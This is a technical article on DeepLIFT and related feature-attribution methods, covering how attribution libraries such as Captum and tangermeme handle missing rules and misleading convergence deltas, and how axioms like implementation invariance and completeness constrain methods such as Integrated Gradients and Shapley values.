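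DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues, and DeepExplainer, the SHAP software's implementation of DeepSHAP, override the gradients of individual operations instead. DeepExplain keeps the ordinary gradient for elementwise products and max pooling, so its scores may not add up when a model contains either. DeepExplainer has rules for both.

DeepExplain uses one reference for all examples and can process many examples at once, while DeepExplainer can average over several references per example but processes one example at a time. kundajelab therefore recommends DeepExplain for many examples with few references, and DeepExplainer for many references or for references that depend on the example.

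The third design relies on PyTorch's modules, the objects that make up a model, such as a linear layer or a ReLU. Programmers can attach a function called a hook to a module, and PyTorch runs it whenever values or gradients pass through. Captum and tangermeme look up each module's type in a table of rules and attach a hook if the type is listed. Captum's table has twelve entries: eight activation functions, three kinds of max pooling, and softmax. According to tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, the library treats any layer missing from its table as linear.

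PyHealth, a library for models of health records, has rules for fewer operations. It temporarily replaces ReLU, sigmoid and tanh modules with wrappers that apply the Rescale rule, and it uses the ordinary gradient everywhere else. Comments in its code describe this fallback as DeepLIFT's linear rule, but that is correct only if the operation is linear.

Hooks also miss operations written directly in the model's code, such as `torch.exp(x)` or `x * y`, because these create no module to attach a hook to. PyTorch's built-in LSTMs and GRUs are modules, but Captum cannot reach the sigmoids and tanhs inside them. Captum's documentation suggests building custom versions from separate parts.

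Tools that use hooks and tools that override gradients both lack RevealCancel, because an ordinary backward pass carries one number per unit and RevealCancel needs two. Captum's documentation still lists the rule as planned for a later release.

### One missing rule in a model of DNA binding

tangermeme's tutorial on the GATA2 model, a BPNet network, demonstrates the failure. The scores for the model's total binding added up without any extra work, but those for its binding profile across 1,000 positions did not. The wrapper that reduces the profile to a single number multiplies the logits by their softmax probabilities, and tangermeme had no rule for that multiplication layer.

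The test sequence contained the strong motif AGATAAG. With 20 shuffled references, the convergence deltas ranged from 0.66 to 1.40, and tangermeme issued a warning. Registering the whole wrapper as a nonlinear operation produced an error, because the standard rule requires the output to be the same size as the input, and the wrapper turns 1,000 numbers into one. The multiplication also exists as a separate layer, and registering only that layer brought the deltas below 0.000001.

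*Tutorial A3* has a similar experiment on Beluga, another model of DNA. There tangermeme disables the rule for ReLUs on purpose.

| Model and rules | Convergence deltas |
|---|---|
| GATA2 profile, custom layer unregistered | 0.66 to 1.40 |
| GATA2 profile, custom layer registered | below 0.000001 |
| Beluga, ReLU rule disabled | 1.8 to 12.1 |
| Beluga, ReLU rule active | 0.00002 to 0.0005 |

The Beluga figures come from a graphics processor, where rounding errors are larger.

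In the GATA2 model, the faulty scores highlighted the same motif as the corrected scores, only too strongly, so they did not look like noise. The error mattered more for a weaker motif, GATAA, which lacks the outer letters of AGATAAG. This motif stood out clearly in the scores before registration and disappeared afterward. The model's predictions support the correction, because AGATAAG produces a clear peak on either side of the motif, while GATAA produces a small bump at most. A researcher who saw only the faulty scores could have concluded that the model predicted much stronger binding at GATAA than it did.

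The tutorial ran Captum on the same profile output. It produced the same faulty scores as tangermeme, but without a warning.

### Wrong scores with a delta of zero

Every DeepLIFT rule should be complete, so a delta larger than rounding error means something has gone wrong. A smaller delta doesn't prove the scores are right, because many different sets of scores have the correct sum.

The layer registered in the GATA2 demonstration is itself an example. It contains a softmax, so each of its outputs depends on all 1,000 logits. The standard rule treats each output as if it depended only on its own logit. Consider a version with three logits, which move from (1, 0, −1) in the reference to (1.1, 1.1, −2.2) in the input. The tutorial does not include this calculation, but it follows from the rule:

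| Logit | Logit × probability, reference | Logit × probability, input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1 to 1.1 | 0.665 | 0.540 | −0.125 |
| Second, 0 to 1.1 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| Third, −1 to −2.2 | −0.090 | −0.040 | 0.050 |
| Sum | 0.575 | 1.040 | 0.465 |

The scores add up to the true change, 0.465, but the first logit's score is negative when it should be positive. Raising that logit from 1 to 1.1 raises the output whether the other two logits have their reference values or their actual ones. The score is negative because the second logit's rise reduced the first one's probability, and the rule attributes that loss to the first logit. For the GATAA motif, the nearly flat predicted profile is therefore better evidence for the corrected scores than the small deltas are.

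In PyHealth, the check has almost no value. The library multiplies all the scores by whatever factor makes them add up, which can hide a missing rule or an error in an existing one. Its source code appears to contain such an error. Extend the saturated network from earlier sections with a third feature:

$$F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) + x_3$$

With a reference of zeros and an input of (1, 1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 2, and the Rescale rule gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. To get the Rescale multiplier, PyHealth scales the signal that arrives at the ReLU, and PyTorch then multiplies the scaled signal by the ReLU's ordinary slope. That slope is 0 here because the ReLU is off, so no scaling can produce the correct multiplier of 0.5. The first two features score 0 and the third scores 1. These sum to 1 instead of 2, so PyHealth doubles every score and returns 0, 0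 and 2. The delta is then exactly 0, even though the two features responsible for half of the change score 0. This is the saturation problem that Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to solve.

### What Captum covers in 2026

The tangermeme tutorial tested an earlier version of Captum. By June 2026, Captum's source code could also intercept function calls during the forward pass, so many operations no longer need a module. It has rules for:

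- exponentials, squares, reciprocal square roots and clamping
- common activation functions such as ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and GELU
- elementwise products, quotients, minimums and maximums
- matrix products, max pooling and softmax

Judging by the code, the GATA2 profile scores should now add up in Captum without registration, because the softmax and the product both have rules. They should also match tangermeme's corrected scores, which rely on the same questionable treatment of softmax.

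It is unclear which release introduced the interception. piwheels' *captum* page dates version 0.8.0 to 27 March 2025 and version 0.9.0, the latest it lists, to 17 April 2026, but does not describe the changes. Users can check an installed copy by searching `deep_lift.py` for the class `_DeepLiftTensorOpMode`.

Captum still has no rule for several operations that are common in transformers and other recent models. A programmer can rewrite most of them using operations that it does cover:

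| Operation without a rule | Replacement |
|---|---|
| SiLU, an activation function | $x$ times sigmoid of $x$ |
| `layer_norm` | subtract the mean, square, average, take the reciprocal square root, multiply |
| Fused attention, which computes a whole attention step in one call | separate matrix products and softmax |
| Matrix products written with `einsum` | `matmul` |
| `log` | a custom module, registered with the standard rule |

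The replacement for fused attention still depends on Captum's softmax rules. The scores from these rules can fail to add up when one logit changes and another does not, as the two-logit examples in the section on multiplication, pooling, softmax and attention showed.

The new mechanism can also compare the wrong values. Captum stacks the inputs and their references into one batch, so the first half of each intermediate result should belong to the inputs and the second half to the references. Before it applies a rule, the code checks only that the tensor (an array of numbers) has an even first dimension and takes part in the gradient computation. For an operation on two tensors, the first dimensions must also match. Some models use the first dimension for the position in the sequence instead of the batch. If the sequence has an even length, Captum then compares the first half of the sequence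 with the second half. If the length is odd, it uses the ordinary gradient.

A weight matrix can pass the check too. Suppose a model computes $x_1 + 3x_2$ by calling `matmul` with a weight matrix of two rows. With one input and one reference, the stacked batch also has two rows. Captum's code then treats the weight 1 as belonging to the input and the weight 3 as belonging to the reference, and gives both features the average, 2, as their multiplier. If the features go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), they score 2 and 2, although the only sensible scores for this linear model are 1 and 3. The total of 4 is still correct, so the delta is 0. With two inputs in the batch, there are four stacked rows, the check fails, and the scores are right. A standard linear module avoids the problem because Captum does not intercept it. These results come from reading the code, not running it.

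Captum's older rules have also had errors. According to a bug report on GitHub, a change between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 made one rule use only the first part of a gradient. The 2026 code for max pooling uses the whole gradient.

Most of tangermeme's general criticisms of Captum still apply. Captum has no official way to register a new layer, so users must edit the internal dictionary `SUPPORTED_NON_LINEAR`. It reports the convergence delta only if the user requests it, and it gives no warning if the delta is large.

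The delta can also be large when nothing has gone wrong. Genomics researchers often adjust the multipliers because a DNA position that holds one letter cannot hold another. Captum applies this adjustment before it calculates the delta. In the tangermeme tutorial, the adjusted scores for total binding had deltas of about −2.3 to −3.8, although the sums were correct to within rounding error before the adjustment. tangermeme avoids this problem by calculating the delta before the adjustment.

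### Checking a model

The safest way to write a PyTorch model for DeepLIFT is still to use a separate module each time the model applies an activation function. Captum's developers recommend this in their FAQ, which does not mention the new interception of function calls, and the approach also works with older versions. Captum stores a module's input and output on the module itself, so using the module a second time overwrites the first values. In the backward pass, Captum deletes the stored values after using them, so it stops with an error when it reaches the same module again. A model that applies ReLU in three places therefore needs three ReLU modules.

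Switching from functions to modules can change the scores. Captum divides the credit differently for the function and module versions of softmax, so anyone comparing scores between models should use the same version in both.

The user should switch the model to evaluation mode before computing scores. Otherwise, dropout, which turns off random units during training, makes the scores unreliable.

The next step is to inspect the delta for each pair of input and reference, without any custom adjustment. Averaging the deltas can hide a problem, since deltas of 1 and −1 for two references average to 0. Captum's `DeepLiftShap` averages the scores over the references but can return a separate delta for each pair. Tangermeme's `print_convergence_deltas` option displays these deltas.

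tangermeme's default warning threshold is 0.001. According to the GATA2 tutorial, a missing rule usually produces deltas above 0.01, while rounding errors usually stay below 0.001. These limits depend on the size of the predictions. A delta of 0.0001 matters little if the predictions are above 0.1, but a delta of 0.00001 is a concern if the predictions are equally small.

Double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits instead of 32, separates the two causes. Rounding errors shrink to almost nothing, while the error from a missing rule remains. For the total-binding output, tangermeme reports these results:

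| Processor and precision | Largest delta over 20 references |
|---|---|
| CPU, 32-bit | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Graphics processor, 32-bit | $9.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| CPU, 64-bit | $4.4 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Graphics processor, 64-bit | $3.3 \times 10^{-16}$ |

Double precision can take considerably longer, so it makes sense to test a few examples this way and run the rest in 32 bits.

Scoring the same input in batches of different sizes is another useful check with recent versions of Captum. In evaluation mode, the scores should agree to within rounding error. If they do not, Captum may have treated some other tensor as a stacked pair of inputs and references, an error that does not always show up in the delta.

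## Should an attribution method ignore how a network is built?

Implementation invariance is a sound requirement for measuring how much each feature contributed to an output, because equivalent networks always produce the same output from the same input. Scores for hidden units are more useful to someone who wants to know how one particular network works. Even invariant methods can disagree about the same function, and a method that is both invariant and complete can still mislead a user about what would happen if a feature changed.

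### The case for invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues start from the definition of attribution, which is assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features. Layers and weights are not part of that definition. They also raise the practical worry described earlier, that training may reach either of two equivalent settings by chance.

*Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends Integrated Gradients to interactions between features, applies the same argument to interaction scores. Its example is a method by Tsang and colleagues that detects interactions from a network's first layer, although two networks that compute the same function can have very different first layers.

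Two other axioms provide a stronger argument. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks equal the same weighted sum of their separate scores. The dummy property is another name for sensitivity(b), under which features with no effect on the function score 0. Suppose a method has both properties, and let $F$ and $G$ be equivalent networks. Then $F - G$ outputs 0 for every input, so every feature must score 0, and linearity gives

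$$0 = A_i(F - G) = A_i(F) - A_i(G)$$

The method therefore gives $F$ and $G$ the same scores. A method that is not invariant must either break linearity or give credit to features that have no effect. Lundstrom and colleagues use the same subtraction to prove that, under these two axioms, a feature's score depends only on the input, the reference and the partial derivative with respect to that feature. The Rescale rule is linear for networks that run side by side, so it must break the dummy property for some networks, including the one that always outputs 0.

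Some researchers accept the requirement but think users can repair the violations. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) cites a demonstration by Montavon and colleagues in which two implementations of one function got very different relevance scores. Its remedy is canonization, which rewrites a network into a standard form before explaining it, for instance by merging batch normalisation into a neighbouring convolution. This helps layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) but not DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, whose scores never change when linear layers merge. It also would not remove the difference between $f$ and $g$, which comes from the position of a bias relative to a ReLU.

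### Questions about one particular network

The main reason not to treat invariance as decisive is that a user may want to know how a particular network computes its answer. For example, one network might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with a single hidden unit, while another adds up two identical units, each with an outgoing weight of ½. At $x = 2$, both output 2, but removing one hidden unit changes the first network's output to 0 and the second's to 1. Anyone who plans to prune or edit a network needs to know about such differences.

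With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives $x$ a score of 2 in both networks, so the input scores do not show whether a network has the single hidden unit or the pair. The hidden-unit scores do, because the single unit gets 2 and each of the paired units gets 1. Conversely, an earlier section described a weight that changes the Rescale scores of a network's features but has no effect on the network's function. So a score that depends on how a network is built is not necessarily informative about its construction.

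Integrated Gradients can also score hidden units, and Lundstrom and colleagues extended this to parts of an image. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked the units of one convolutional layer by how much of the attribution for the right-hand light passed through them. When they removed the top 1% of units, the attributions moved to the left-hand light and the classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. When they removed the top 1% for the whole image, the attributions scattered and the confidence fell to 0.939. These rankings depend on how the network is built, and they should, because an equivalent network may not contain the same units.

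Wanting to understand how a network works is therefore a good reason to score its hidden units. It is a weaker reason to accept feature scores that differ between networks that compute the same function, because a user who sees only those scores cannot tell which part comes from the function and which from the layers.

### Invariant methods that disagree

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both complete and implementation invariant, yet they can divide the same change differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to the smaller feature, $x_1$. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because it averages over both orders of switching the features from their reference values to their input values, and the output rises only when the second feature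 is switched.

They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Their objections to the Shapley value are practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and $10{,}000!$ possible orders, and even one order takes 10,000 calls to the network. The mixed inputs may also be unlike anything the network saw in training.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example that favours Integrated Gradients. The function is $x_1^{100}\,x_2$, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2), so the output rises from 0 to $2^{101}$. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, in proportion to the exponents. They find the equal split naive because the product contains $x_1$ a hundred times.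 But a user who asks what happens when a feature is missing could reasonably prefer the equal split.

### What the axioms prove

Both methods belong to a larger family. A path method follows some route $\gamma(t)$ from the reference to the input and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x, x', F) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

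Integrated Gradients uses the straight line. The Shapley value averages over $n!$ routes that change one feature at a time.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the dummy property. They took this result from work by Friedman (2004) on cost sharing, the problem of dividing the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the two settings differ in ways that affect the proof:

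| | Cost sharing | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Can a larger input lower the output? | No | Yes |
| Smoothness of the function | Continuous derivatives | Kinks allowed |
| Reference | Zero | Any input |
| Scores | Never negative | Positive or negative |

Friedman's theorem concerns routes on which no feature ever reverses direction, and averages over such routes. For neural networks, the four axioms also admit routes that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function $x_1x_2$ with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). Their route goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then back down to (1, 0):

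- On the first leg $x_2$ rises while $x_1$ is 0, so the output doesn't change.
- On the second leg $x_1$ rises while $x_2$ is 1, which adds 1 to the score for $x_1$.
- On the third leg $x_2$ falls while $x_1$ is 1, which subtracts 1 from the score for $x_2$.

The scores are 1 and −1, which add up to the true change of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But $x_2$ has the same value in the input and the reference, and no route without reversals could give it a negative score here.

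Longer detours make this worse. For the same function with an input of (1, 1), the straight line gives ½ to each feature. If the route first goes once around the square in the same direction, the scores become 1½ and −½, and each extra loop moves another 1 from $x_2$ to $x_1$. Implementation invariance therefore ensures that equivalent networks get the same scores, but it does not prevent the kind of arbitrary transfer between features that the zero-output network causes in DeepLIFT.

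Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average of path methods if the paths may include reversals. But they repaired the original claim by adding a fifth axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their reference values towards their actual ones. For functions with continuous derivatives, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy property and this axiom are exactly the averages of path methods without reversals. The result extends to ReLU networks wherever the scores exist, provided that almost none of the paths run along kinks.

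### Singling out Integrated Gradients

The repaired theorem still allows both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. The Google paper also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, meaning that interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. Lerma and Lucas disproved this with a method whose path is straight wherever the symmetry condition applies and bends elsewhere. They considered their example artificial and saw no reason to abandon straight lines.

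Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method to satisfy any one of these sets of conditions:

1. It follows a single route without reversals, preserves symmetry, and gives the same scores if someone converts a feature to other units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius.
2. It satisfies completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, the condition on units, and proportionality. Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, and it requires scores proportional to the features' values.
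3. It satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property and symmetric monotonicity. Under symmetric monotonicity, if one function responds to a feature at least as strongly everywhere as another function responds to some other feature, the first feature's score per unit of change must be at least as large. ReLU networks also require non-decreasing positivity or a version of this axiom that copes with kinks.
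4. It divides products of powers in proportion to their exponents, and its scores for a function's Taylor approximations approach its scores for the function. This proof covers analytic functions, which excludes ReLU networks.

Each set contains a condition that rules out the Shapley value, and a reader who rejects that condition has no reason to accept the conclusion. The condition in the first set is the single route, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify on the grounds that it takes little computation. The condition in the second is proportionality. In the earlier example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (3, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the output in the ratio 3 to 1, while the Shapley values are in the ratio 5 to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality makes more sense for investors who pool their money than for the features of a model. They also think a single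 best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

These theorems all define an attribution method as a rule that takes a function, an input and a reference. This definition makes every method implementation invariant, which excludes DeepLIFT, so none of the theorems ranks it.

### Moving the zero point of the data

The choice of reference can change the scores as much as the choice of method. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested this by adding a constant to the input data. They trained a classifier of MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then shifted the values to run from −1 to 0. To compensate, they changed the biases in the first layer:

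$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\mathsf T}m$$

where $w$ holds a unit's weights and $m$ is the shift. Every hidden unit then has the same value as before, and so does the output.

The gradient also stayed the same, but gradient-times-input did not. Integrated Gradients changed when the reference was a vector of zeros in both cases, but not when it was a black image. An example with one pixel shows why. Suppose a network outputs $x$, and the pixel is 0.8. Its score is 0.8 against a reference of 0. After the shift, the pixel is −0.2 and the network computes $x + 1$. The output then falls from 1 at a reference of 0 to 0.8 at the pixel's value, so the score is −0.2. If the reference is instead −1, the new value of black, the score is again 0.8. Every complete method gives these scores, including DeepLIFT.

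Implementation invariance does not apply here, because $x$ and $x + 1$ are different functions. Kindermans and colleagues therefore propose a separate requirement, input invariance: if a shift in the input does not change the predictions, it must not change the scores either.

They then used shifts that differ from pixel to pixel. The black reference also failed with a checkerboard shift, because a uniform image no longer matched the shifted background. When the shift was built from a drawing of a cat and limited to ±0.3 per pixel, Integrated Gradients' explanation for a digit showed a visible cat with either reference. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

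These failures all come from choosing the reference by a fixed convention. If the user shifts the reference by the same amount as the input, $x - x'$ and every gradient along the path stay the same, so Integrated Gradients gives the original scores for any constant shift. DeepLIFT does too, because every hidden unit keeps its original value for both the input and the reference. After the first shift, a reference of zeros means a white image, so the scores correctly explain the difference from a white image, which is probably not the comparison the user intended.

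This matters in practice because programmers often subtract the average from their data before training. A default reference of zeros, like Captum's, then represents an average input instead of an empty one.

### What a complete score cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that we can't safely infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score of 0 that the feature doesn't matter. People often make these inferences. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

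A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the reference be 0 and the input 2, and join the values in each row by straight lines:

| Model | Output at 0 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Both models' outputs rise by 1 from the reference to the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But near the input, increasing the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

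The general theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the reference (or some of the references, if there are several) lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
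- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now let a user try to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart from the score alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates on the two kinds, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

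$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which random guessing also achieves. The proof constructs two models with the same score and opposite behaviour, as in the table.

The theorem too defines attributions for functions, so it does not directly cover DeepLIFT, whose scores depend on how the network is built. The theorem's counterexamples still apply to DeepLIFT, because one can build each as a network in which only the feature in question is connected to the output. DeepLIFT must then give that feature the whole change in output.

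This result describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if small changes to it would have an unusually large effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. They did not test DeepLIFT, but it would do no better where it gives almost the same scores as Integrated Gradients.

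Both questions concern small changes around the input, and comparing the input with a distant reference is a poor way to answer them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. By their calculation, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changes of 5% in ten features move the output by more than 1%. That test never raises a false alarm and detects over 90% of real effects, provided the output cannot change faster than the inputs.

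### Layer-wise relevance propagation on transformers

Recent work on LRP raises the same issues for language models. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors and passes credit back through the softmax. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the values. You et al. asked whether these methods still violate implementation invariance and how well they approximate leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in output when one feature is removed.

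An earlier section described their proof for AttnLRP, the regrouped product $x_1x_2x_3$, and their test with two orders of multiplication in linear attention. The two models in that test shared their weights and classified about 85% of shrunken MNIST digits correctly. The table gives the average correlations:

| Method | Between the two models | With leave-one-out, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
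| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 and −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

AttnLRP still violates implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, but its scores conflict with the leave-one-out scores, and You et al. conclude that invariance is necessary but not sufficient.

However, leave-one-out is a debatable standard. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), removing any one feature lowers the output from 24 to 0, so the three scores add up to 72. In the two-input saturated network from earlier sections, both leave-one-out scores are 0. A complete method must therefore give different scores from leave-one-out in both cases.

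You and colleagues also tested BERT, a 12-layer transformer, on film reviews. On short reviews, AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 and CP-LRP's was 0.52. On longer ones, they were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Treating the attention weights as fixed helped most in the middle and later layers, which suggests the softmax rule causes much of the error there. A test that removed words in order of score was less conclusive, with AttnLRP slightly ahead on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones.

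They propose no remedy. Canonization has helped with batch normalisation, but they point out that it does not address products or softmax.

The result for products carries over to DeepLIFT most directly. As with the regrouped product, DeepLIFT's equal split matches AttnLRP when the reference is all zeros, provided that the linear-attention model has no biases. The two explanations for the softmax error carry over less well. The first is that AttnLRP uses the slope of the softmax at the actual input, which can miss the effect of completely removing a word, whereas DeepLIFT's rules use finite differences. The second is that AttnLRP credits the uniform attention weights that a softmax produces even without evidence. DeepLIFT subtracts the reference weights, so weights that are uniform in both runs get no credit. DeepLIFT's softmax rules have other faults, which the experiments on BERT do not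 measure.
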